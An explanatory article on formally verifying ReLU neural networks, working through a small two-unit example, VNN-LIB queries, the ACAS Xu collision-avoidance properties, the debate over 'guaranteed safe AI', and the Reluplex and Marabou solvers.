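# Specifying, constraining and auditing neural networks with formal templates and solvers

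## Trained networks, formulas, templates and solvers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set from examples during training. The weights then stay fixed, and the trained network turns one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor) into another. Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving statements about programs, and a trained network is a rather simple program. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both subjects back to Alan Turing. In 1948 Turing described trainable "unorganized machines", an early form of neural network, and in 1949 he proved that a small program computes factorials correctly.

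People can prove narrow statements about a neural network, such as that a slight change in brightness never changes an image's label, or that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead. These proofs are possible because the most common networks have a simple mathematical structure. Nobody can prove that a network recognises cats, because nobody has a formula for what a cat looks like.

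### A function made of linear pieces

A feed-forward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function. In a ReLU network that function is relu(z) = max(0, z). A unit is on when its output is positive and off when it is zero, and the activation pattern for a given input is which units are on.

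Once the pattern of on and off units is known, the network is a linear function plus a constant. A unit that is on passes its weighted sum along unchanged, a unit that is off outputs zero, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) write the result as y = Tx + t in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, where T is the product of the layers' weight matrices with the rows of the "off" units set to zero. All the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, and there are finitely many regions because there are finitely many patterns.

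A network with two inputs and two units is enough to see this:

N(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1.

The allowed inputs fill a square. Its diagonals, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern.

| Units on | Region | N on the region | Largest value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | right: x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
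| relu(x1 + x2) only | top: x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| relu(x1 − x2) only | bottom: x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| neither | left: x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

For instance, at the input (0.5, 0.25), both units are on, and N = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is 2·x1. The formulas for neighbouring regions give the same value along their shared edge, so the graph of N has creases but no jumps. The last column shows that the largest output is 2, which N reaches along the whole right-hand side of the square, where x1 = 1.

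Deeper networks work the same way, except that a later unit's boundary in input space is straight only within each region defined by the earlier layers and can bend where it crosses from one region into another.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use and traced small errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. The definitions differ on the network relu(x) − relu(−x), which returns x, a single linear function, but has one pattern for positive x, another for negative x and a third at x = 0. All six definitions give four regions for N, because its four patterns have four different formulas.

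### Specifications, counterexamples and proofs

A specification is a formula that defines which outputs are allowed for which inputs. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) split it into a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy for all of those inputs. For N, the precondition might be that the input lies in the square, and the postcondition that N ≤ 2. This specification holds, but it fails if the postcondition is changed to N ≤ 1.5. The input (1, 0) is then a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample.

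Confirming that no counterexample exists takes a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that there are none. Users typically give the solver the negation of the specification, so to prove N ≤ 2 they ask for a point in the square where N > 2. On the right-hand triangle this means 2·x1 > 2 with x1 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The top triangle would need x1 + x2 > 2 with neither input above 1, the bottom one x1 − x2 > 2 with x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1, and the left one 0 > 2. None of the four cases has a solution, which proves that N ≤ 2 throughout the square. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used their solver this way in *Reluplex*, where "satisfiable" meant that an input breaks the property and "unsatisfiable" meant that the property holds.

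Testing is much easier but shows less. The claim that N never exceeds 1.99 is false, but it fails only in a thin strip covering about one four-hundredth of the square. A hundred inputs drawn at random will all satisfy the claim roughly 78% of the time. A regular grid can do worse. If we divide the square into 20 by 20 cells and test the centre of each, the largest output is 1.9, so all 400 tests pass.

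Katz and colleagues studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace a lookup table of over two gigabytes. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient because the networks are continuous functions and a fault may lie between any two tested encounters. A failed test is conclusive, however, because the failing input is a counterexample.

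A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats these as the most important properties for classifying verifiers from a safety standpoint. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that always returns "unknown" is sound.

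A more useful sound tool might look at each unit of N separately. On the square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are each at most 2, so each unit's output is at most 2, which quickly proves N ≤ 4. The tool would answer "unknown" on N ≤ 3, although the statement is true, because checking the units separately misses that the two never reach 2 at the same input. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that incomplete verifiers like this one may miss a proof that exists, but any proof they find is valid. Singh and colleagues note that the leading verifiers are incomplete in general, and that more precision takes more computing time. Completeness takes a lot of computation even for plain ReLU networks, where the problem is NP-complete. Soundness usually means soundness for exact real numbers, which floating-point arithmetic only approximates.

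### Templates

A solver can do more than check a finished statement. Given a formula with unknowns left in it, it can search for values of the unknowns that make the formula true. Training does something similar by repeated small adjustments, without the guarantee. A template is a formula, program or architecture with a fixed form and blanks that a solver or training fills in. Different research communities use such forms for different ends:

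- A property with slots: Albarghouthi's general form, "for any input x, the neural network produces an output that ...", becomes a specification once someone completes the sentence.
- An architecture: relu(a·x1 + b·x2) + relu(c·x1 + d·x2) leaves four weights for training to choose, and no choice of them can make the output negative.
- A safety certificate: a function of fixed form, say a quadratic with unknown coefficients, can show that a system under a network's control never leaves its safe states, once a solver or training has found coefficients that work.
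- A program with holes: "if x1 > ? then return ? else return ?" is a program sketch, which a solver completes so that it imitates a network or meets a specification.
- A patch: a correction of fixed form, such as an amount to add to each weight in one layer, repairs a faulty network when a solver can find amounts that make the specification hold.

A template's fixed form determines some of its behavior before anyone fills in the blanks. With any weights, the architecture in the list gives a non-negative output, which is useful if the output is meant to be a distance. It also returns zero at the input (0, 0), so training cannot help if the task requires a different value there. A complete solver can report that a template has no acceptable filling, whereas training that ends with inadequate weights does not show whether better ones exist.

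### What a computer can list and what it cannot

The proof that N ≤ 2 covered all four cases. Much of ordinary program checking also consists of listing cases and ruling them out. For a larger network, the cases could be the inputs, the weight settings or the activation patterns, but listing each presents a different obstacle.

Inputs are continuous, so any finite grid over the square leaves gaps. A finer grid soon has too many points to check. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, and trying a hundred values for each already gives ten billion combinations. A handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. In 2016, Huang and colleagues proposed a method that replaces the region around an input with a finite set of points. Katz and colleagues objected that its proofs hold only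 on the assumption that the finite set faithfully represents the infinite one.

Weight settings are continuous too, so they cannot be listed one by one as programs can. A program is a string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so a computer can list all programs in order of length and try the short ones first. Storing each weight in 32 bits makes the number of settings finite, but the four-weight architecture above, with two units, would still have 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, of them.

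If a solver treats a network's weights as unknowns, the constraints become polynomial equations, because weights in successive layers multiply one another. Checking a fixed network needs only linear constraints. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that deciding whether a two-layer network can fit given data to within a given error is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables, with whole-number coefficients, has a real root. It also shows that some training problems have no optimal solution in fractions, even when all the data are fractions. The best weights for these problems are irrational numbers like √2, or far more complicated ones, so a search through ever finer fractions approaches the optimum but never reaches it. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021)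 offers its own hardness result as an explanation of why the solvers that handle large NP-complete problems seem to be of no use for training. These results concern the worst case and apply when a guaranteed answer is required. Ordinary training routinely finds good weights, but it cannot certify that they are the best, or that none exist when it fails.

A network has finitely many activation patterns, which makes verification possible. By treating the input as an unknown, a solver can check the infinitely many points in the region for one pattern with a single linear problem. But n units allow up to 2^n patterns. For one ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns, far too many for any computer to check one by one.

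The true number is often much smaller. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, not eight. In general, a single layer of n units on d inputs has at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n and the sum stops at n if d is larger. This bound is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for N and about 2 × 10^10 for 300 units on five inputs. At a thousand linear problems a second, a computer would solve that many in under eight months.

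A deep network can have far more linear regions than a shallow one with the same number of units. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input and four units per layer whose output zigzags, with each further layer multiplying the number of linear pieces by four. With 75 layers, or 300 units, it has 4^75 regions, more than 10^45, while a single layer of 300 units on one input has at most 301. This requires carefully chosen weights, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, argue that training does not produce them. They proved that, for random weights under certain assumptions, the average number of activation patterns in a network with n units and d inputs grows roughly as n^d/d!, regardless of depth. In their experiments on MNIST, they counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space, and the count stayed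 near n²/2 throughout training.

That bound is encouraging for a network with five inputs, but it is an average, so a particular network may exceed it. When the inputs outnumber the units, as they easily do with images, the bound returns to 2^n and is no help. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the patterns exactly is intractable (#P-hard) even with one hidden layer, so a verifier cannot efficiently find out in advance how many it has to deal with.

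Which of these obstacles a method meets depends mostly on whether the weights are already fixed.

| Method | Continuous inputs | Activation patterns | Continuous weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | yes, and it only samples them | no | no |
| Exact checking | yes, as unknowns in a solver | yes | no |
| Bounding and splitting | yes, as whole sets at once | only where the bounds are too loose | no |
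| Building or training under a constraint | yes, if the promise covers all inputs | only if a verifier must check the result | yes |
| Safety certificates | yes, as states of the system | yes, if the controller or certificate is a ReLU network | yes, as the certificate's coefficients |
| Replacing a network with a program | yes, to prove anything about the program | only in a comparison with the network | only for constants in the holes |
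| Auditing internal parts | yes, if the claim covers all inputs | yes, for the same claims | no |
| Repair | yes | yes, unless the patch leaves the patterns alone | yes |

Repair is the hardest task, because it requires choosing new weights and then showing that they work on every input the specification covers. Language models fit the scheme less well. Their inputs are strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so a computer could in principle list them, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

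## Writing down what the component must do

A solver can only check what someone has written as a formula, and for most networks that formula comes from one of a few templates. In the table, f and g are networks, x and x′ are inputs, and "within ε" means no coordinate differs by more than ε. The last column fills in each template for N, assuming N controls an alarm that sounds when its output exceeds 1.5.

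| Property | Formula | For N |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | for every x within ε of a given input x0, f leads to the same decision at x as at x0 | holds at (0.5, 0.25) with ε = 0.25 |
| Input-output range ("if-then") | if a ≤ x ≤ b, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d | if x1 ≤ 0, then 0 ≤ N ≤ 1 |
| Monotonicity in input i | if xi ≤ x′i and the other coordinates are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | holds for x1, fails for x2 |
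| Global robustness | if x and x′ are within δ of each other, then −η ≤ f(x) − f(x′) ≤ η | holds with η = 2δ |
| Agreement of two networks | −η ≤ f(x) − g(x) ≤ η for every allowed x | holds with η = 0.1 if g is N with relu(0.9·x1 + x2) as its first unit |

At (0.5, 0.25), N is 1 and the alarm is silent. Within 0.25 of that point, x1 is at most 0.75, so N is at most 1.5 and the alarm stays silent. With ε = 0.3, the property fails because N is 1.6 at (0.8, 0.25).

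Collins Aerospace applies three of these templates to networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining working life. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this application among the benchmarks of an annual contest between verifiers. The robustness properties let between 2 and 16 sensor readings vary by 5% to 40%. The monotonicity properties shift readings by 5% to 20%, and the if-then properties set an expected range for the estimate given ranges for the inputs. Each robustness or monotonicity property applies only near one recorded input, so a proof doesn't cover a flight with very different readings.

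Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the network. Raising x1 never lowers N, because x1 enters both units with a positive weight. But with x1 = 0, raising x2 from −1 to 0 lowers N from 1 to 0. The counterexample is the pair of inputs, since neither input violates the property alone. Database designers need networks that estimate how many records a search will return to be monotonic, because widening a search cannot reduce that number.

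Global robustness also compares two runs, but it covers the whole input space instead of the surroundings of one input. A yes-or-no decision cannot strictly satisfy it, because the alarm has to switch on somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that line, such as (0.75, 0) and (0.76, 0), can be arbitrarily close. Users must either exempt inputs near the line or limit the change in the numerical output, as the table does. Fairness queries also compare two runs, for applicants who differ only in, say, their sex. Comparing two runs doubles the number of inputs and units that a branch-and-bound verifier must handle. Properties over many successive steps, such as the stability of a controlled aircraft, usually also need a certificate.

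### Why a query describes the violation

As in the proof that N ≤ 2, the user checks that N never exceeds 2.5 by asking for an input at which it does. VNN-LIB is a language for such queries that most verifiers accept. In its version 2.0, after a line with the version number, the query is:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
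(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The comparison sign comes first in each assertion, and indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1. The first four assertions are the precondition, and the last is the negation of the postcondition. N never exceeds 2 on the square, so a complete solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. If the last line were the postcondition itself, (<= Y[0] 2.5), the solver could return "satisfiable" after finding one input that satisfies it, such as (0, 0), which would show nothing about the rest of the square.

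Negation also turns "and" into "or". A ten-class image classifier is robust if the right class outscores each of the nine others. It violates this property if at least one of the nine scores as high or higher, so the query joins nine alternatives with "or".

A mistake in the query can also produce "unsatisfiable". If the user swaps the bounds on x1 and asks for x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ −1, no input qualifies, and the solver will return "unsatisfiable" for any network. To catch this mistake, the user can delete the last assertion and confirm that the solver can satisfy the others.

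### The ACAS Xu properties

The best-known specifications in the field are the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu prototype. Its designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six layers and takes the distance to the other aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

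All ten properties are if-then statements. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Property 5 requires the advisory "strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. To check property 3, the solver searches the stated range for an input at which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four other advisories. This condition is written as four inequalities joined by "and".

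Verifiers check the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. Entrants in the 2026 contest had 116 seconds for each query.

A set of networks could satisfy all ten properties and still steer two aircraft into each other, because none of the properties covers how the aircraft move after the advisory. Each property is a formula about one run of one network.

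### What VNN-LIB 1.0 lacked

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had become the common format for queries, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with it. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers wrote tools that accepted incompatible dialects. A query did not record whether its numbers were exact real numbers or the floating-point numbers that computers use. The format also did not define which mathematical problem a query stood for, so nobody could prove that a solver had answered it correctly.

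A query could also refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file. This meant that they verified a different file from the one they deployed, and that a solver could not reuse what it had worked out about one copy for the other. Some benchmark designers built part of the specification into the network. For an aircraft-taxiing controller, the permitted output depended on the input, so they added connections that copied the inputs to the output. For a power-grid network, the constraints contained sines and cosines, which they computed in extra layers.

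Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and lets a query declare several networks. With the same bounds on the square for both inputs, this query checks that N is monotone in x1:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network M
  (equal-to N)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
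```

The phrase "equal-to" means that M is the same file as N, so the solver can apply bounds from one to the other. The phrase "isomorphic-to" marks two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to hidden layers. For example, a user could ask whether both units of N can exceed 1 at the same input. They cannot, because x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 > 1 add up to 2·x1 > 2, which is impossible on the square.

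Every declaration now includes a number type. The type "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues kept this option because many existing solvers work that way, but the user has to select it.

The meaning of a query was harder to define, because a query refers to a network in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format. ONNX has no formal semantics and changes with every release. Roy and colleagues therefore defined VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any file format must supply, including its number types and the function each file represents. A query's meaning is incomplete until the format supplies these. They checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. A working group set out in 2024 to write a semantics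 for part of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date.

Version 2.0 still limits which properties can be expressed. Assertions can use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so sines and cosines still have to be built into the network. A query can check only whether some input satisfies the assertions, not whether every state of a system has at least one safe action. Even so, version 2.0 was adopted quickly. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions, and four more, including a monotonicity test for ACAS Xu, came only in version 2.0. These four supplied 200 of the contest's 3,618 queries.

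### Concepts that have no formula

The inputs of an ACAS Xu network have a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles. The inputs of a camera network are brightness values, and no range of brightness values defines the images that contain a pedestrian. Anyone who had a formula for those images could use it as the classifier instead of training one. People therefore write formulas for narrower properties.

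Local robustness is the most common substitute. A person labels a photograph, and the formula requires the network to give the same label to all images close to it. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, each colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. Proofs for a thousand photographs would leave out almost every other picture of a pedestrian, including one of the same pedestrian a step further to the left.

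A generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers, can describe a more meaningful set. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. Together, the two form one network with five inputs. The specification requires that when the requested distance lies in a small range, the estimate lies in a slightly larger range with the same centre. The solver doesn't need a formula for "vehicle" because the generator supplies the images.

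The proof covers only images the generator can produce, and five numbers cannot describe everything a camera might capture. It also does not show that the vehicle in a generated image appears at the requested distance. The discriminator is a weak check on this because developers train it together with the generator, and the two may have the same error.

The MetaRoom benchmark uses the geometry of 3D room scans, instead of a learned generator, to compute what a camera would see after moving. This removes the doubt about the generator, but the movements are only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

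For text, the substitute is a box around a set of sentences. The safeNLP benchmark concerns small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, for instance by recognising when a user is asking whether it is human. Its designers took a sentence and produced variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They used a network called Sentence-BERT to turn each variant into a list of numbers (an embedding), then drew the smallest box containing all of these points. The specification requires the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, to give every point in the box the same, correct label. The benchmark has 1,080 such specifications, and the boxes have 30 dimensions.

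Suppose the embeddings had only two dimensions and two variants had embeddings at (0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5). The box would also contain (0.6, 0.1). That point may belong to a sentence with a different meaning, and the specification would then require a wrong answer. It may also belong to no sentence, in which case a counterexample there is harmless. A rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The construction also depends on Sentence-BERT, which nobody has verified, to place similar sentences close together.

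Geng and colleagues proposed building specifications from activation patterns. The user records which units are on and which are off for nearly all the training examples of a class. The specification requires every input that matches this partial pattern to receive that class. For N, one such specification is "if both units are off, the alarm is silent". It holds on the entire left-hand triangle, a quarter of the square, whereas a local robustness property covers only a small patch.

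These regions can be large because they follow the network's own divisions of the input space, but those divisions may not match the intended concept. If a picture of a lamp post produces the "pedestrian" pattern, the proof guarantees that the network will call it a pedestrian. The proof does not cover a picture of a real pedestrian that produces an unusual pattern. Only testing on labelled examples can show how well the pattern matches the concept.

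### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

The requirement on a whole system can sometimes be written as a formula even when the requirement on one of its components cannot. "The network recognises every pedestrian" has no formula, but "the car never touches a pedestrian" can have one if somebody models the street and treats people as bodies with positions and speeds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general form of this approach. The developer supplies a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects in terms of that model. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

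Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator (level 1) through causal models that experts have fully audited (level 3) to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics (level 4). Specifications range from a panel's judgement (level 1) through hand-written formulas for limited properties (level 3) to a formula for everything people might want (level 7). The ACAS Xu properties would belong at level 3. A developer can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of a car's sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

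"Harmful" is difficult to formalise. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, so the world model would need to be extremely detailed. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but this needs a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it.

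Critics of the proposal object that nobody can write the specification or the world model for an open environment, and that a proof about a crude model guarantees nothing about the world. For a program that sends messages over the internet, a specification that rules out damage to other people's servers would have to cover flaws in those servers that nobody has discovered. Biology is harder still, because proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. A leading simulation of 2022 covered one stripped-down bacterial cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells,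 which someone has to measure.

Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε, and in an open environment the evidence would come largely from observation and testing.

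Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible actions without assigning probabilities, so that the verifier must check all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but the specification becomes harder to meet as the set grows. For example, a car that must be safe whatever pedestrians do may have to drive very slowly past every one.

They also argue that an AI system could only pose a serious danger if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a plan needs accurate predictions only along its own course, while a proof has to cover every course the system might take. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Engineers can then monitor the assumptions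 while the system runs and, in a self-driving car, switch to a backup when an assumption fails. Critics can accept all of this and still object to calling a conclusion "guaranteed" when it depends on doubtful assumptions.

Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it bans the sale of drugs without them. As evidence that proofs are feasible, he describes an automated method that extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python code. His group then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly. The example supports optimism about verifiers, but it doesn't show that specifications are easier to write, because addition already has a formula.

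More recent work has not settled the dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities, but concedes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models as they go, together with a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduces. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a sceptical survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. A model with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a rare but important situation.

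The two sides agree more on narrower targets. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Dalrymple and colleagues list several tasks that need no elaborate specification, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. An if-then formula is enough to specify what the synthesiser must not make if "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, but the developer again needs a model of the human body if it means anything that could make people ill.

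## Exact checks with SMT and integer-programming solvers

The hand proof that N ≤ 2 solved one linear problem for each of four activation patterns. Larger networks have too many patterns for that, so exact verifiers use solvers that can rule out many patterns at once. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles logical formulas built from arithmetic statements. In such a formula, a ReLU with input z and output y becomes "either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0". A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver does not accept "or", but it can require some variables in its linear constraints to be whole numbers.

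### A ReLU as four inequalities

The MILP encoding replaces the "or" with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the encoding is:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

When d = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this forces y = z, so the unit is on. When d = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0, so the unit is off. A unit needs no d if its bounds already determine whether it is on or off. As Soltanalian (2026) notes in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, the encoding is then y = z if l ≥ 0, or y = 0 if u ≤ 0.

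Both units of N have l = −2 and u = 2 on the square. The constraints for the first unit are

y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1 + x2, y1 ≤ 2·d1, y1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − d1),

and the second unit has the same ones with x1 − x2 in place of x1 + x2. To ask whether N can reach 2.5, the user adds y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5. Since N never exceeds 2 on the square, the solver reports that there is no solution. If the user asks for at least 1.9 instead, the solver can return (1, 1), where the output is 2.

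A MILP solver first lets each d take any value between 0 and 1, instead of trying every combination of zeros and ones. This leaves an ordinary linear problem, in which the largest output for N is 3. That rules out an output of 3.5 immediately, but to rule out 2.5 the solver has to start fixing values of d at 0 or 1.

The bounds l and u affect both speed and correctness. With l = −100 and u = 100, the encoding is still exact, but the easier problem allows outputs up to 101 and rules out almost nothing. Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they can make the result wrong. With u = 0.9, neither unit could exceed 0.9, so the solver would report that N never reaches 1.9 when it can.

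### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex because existing solvers could not handle the ACAS Xu networks. They tried four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit per query. Two of the SMT solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three, each in about a second, but ran out of time whenever it had to split the problem into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

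Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Simplex starts from a trial assignment and moves variables back within their bounds, keeping all the equations true as it goes. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. For the query "N is at least 1.9", it could proceed as follows:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 1.9. Because the output equals f1 + f2, it also raises f1 to 1.9.
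2. All the linear constraints now hold, but b1 is 0 while f1 is 1.9, which violates the first ReLU. Reluplex repairs it by raising b1 to 1.9.
3. Because b1 = x1 + x2, the inputs have to change too. Reluplex sets x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.9.
4. This makes b2 = x1 − x2 = 0.1 while f2 is still 0, which violates the second ReLU. Reluplex raises f2 to 0.1, and the output rises to 2.
5. Every constraint holds, so the answer is "satisfiable", with the input (1, 0.9).

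This run never had to consider separate cases. Reluplex splits on a unit, trying it first as on and then as off, only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex also tightens bounds during the search. If N must be at least 2.5 and neither unit can exceed 2, each unit must output at least 0.5. Both units are therefore on, so the output is 2·x1, which cannot reach 2.5. This proves the property without any splits, whereas the hand proof needed four cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. When a contradiction depends only on earlier splits, Reluplex can undo several later splits at once.

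| ACAS Xu property | Networks tested | Result | Total time for the solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | 42 | proved | 8 hours |
| 4 | 42 | proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 1 each | proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7 | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8 | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged its violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The violation of property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that had already appeared in simulations.

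For property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits over the 41 networks it solved, or roughly 37,000 per network, compared with up to 10^90 activation patterns in each. These results were a breakthrough in 2017, when earlier tools handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. However, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so it did not strictly guarantee that its proofs were correct.

### Marabou 2.0

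Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that no longer repairs ReLU constraints one at a time, but uses a procedure called DeepSoI. DeepSoI adds up how far the current assignment is from satisfying each ReLU constraint and tries to reduce the total, partly by random moves. If the total reaches zero, it has found a solution. If it gets stuck, it splits on the unit that affects the total most.

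Marabou 2.0 recomputes bounds for the whole network after every split. It supports more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint, up from two in the first version, and can divide a query among several processors. Users can also have it tighten the bounds and then pass the query to Gurobi as a mixed-integer linear program, because the two solvers tend to do well on different queries.

When Marabou finds a query unsatisfiable, it can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. The certificate is a tree of the splits, and each branch ends in a linear equation that cannot hold within the variables' bounds. For the query N ≥ 2.5, one such equation is y1 + y2 = 2·x1, since the left side must be at least 2.5 and the right side is at most 2. In 2024, producing certificates did not yet work with parallel solving.

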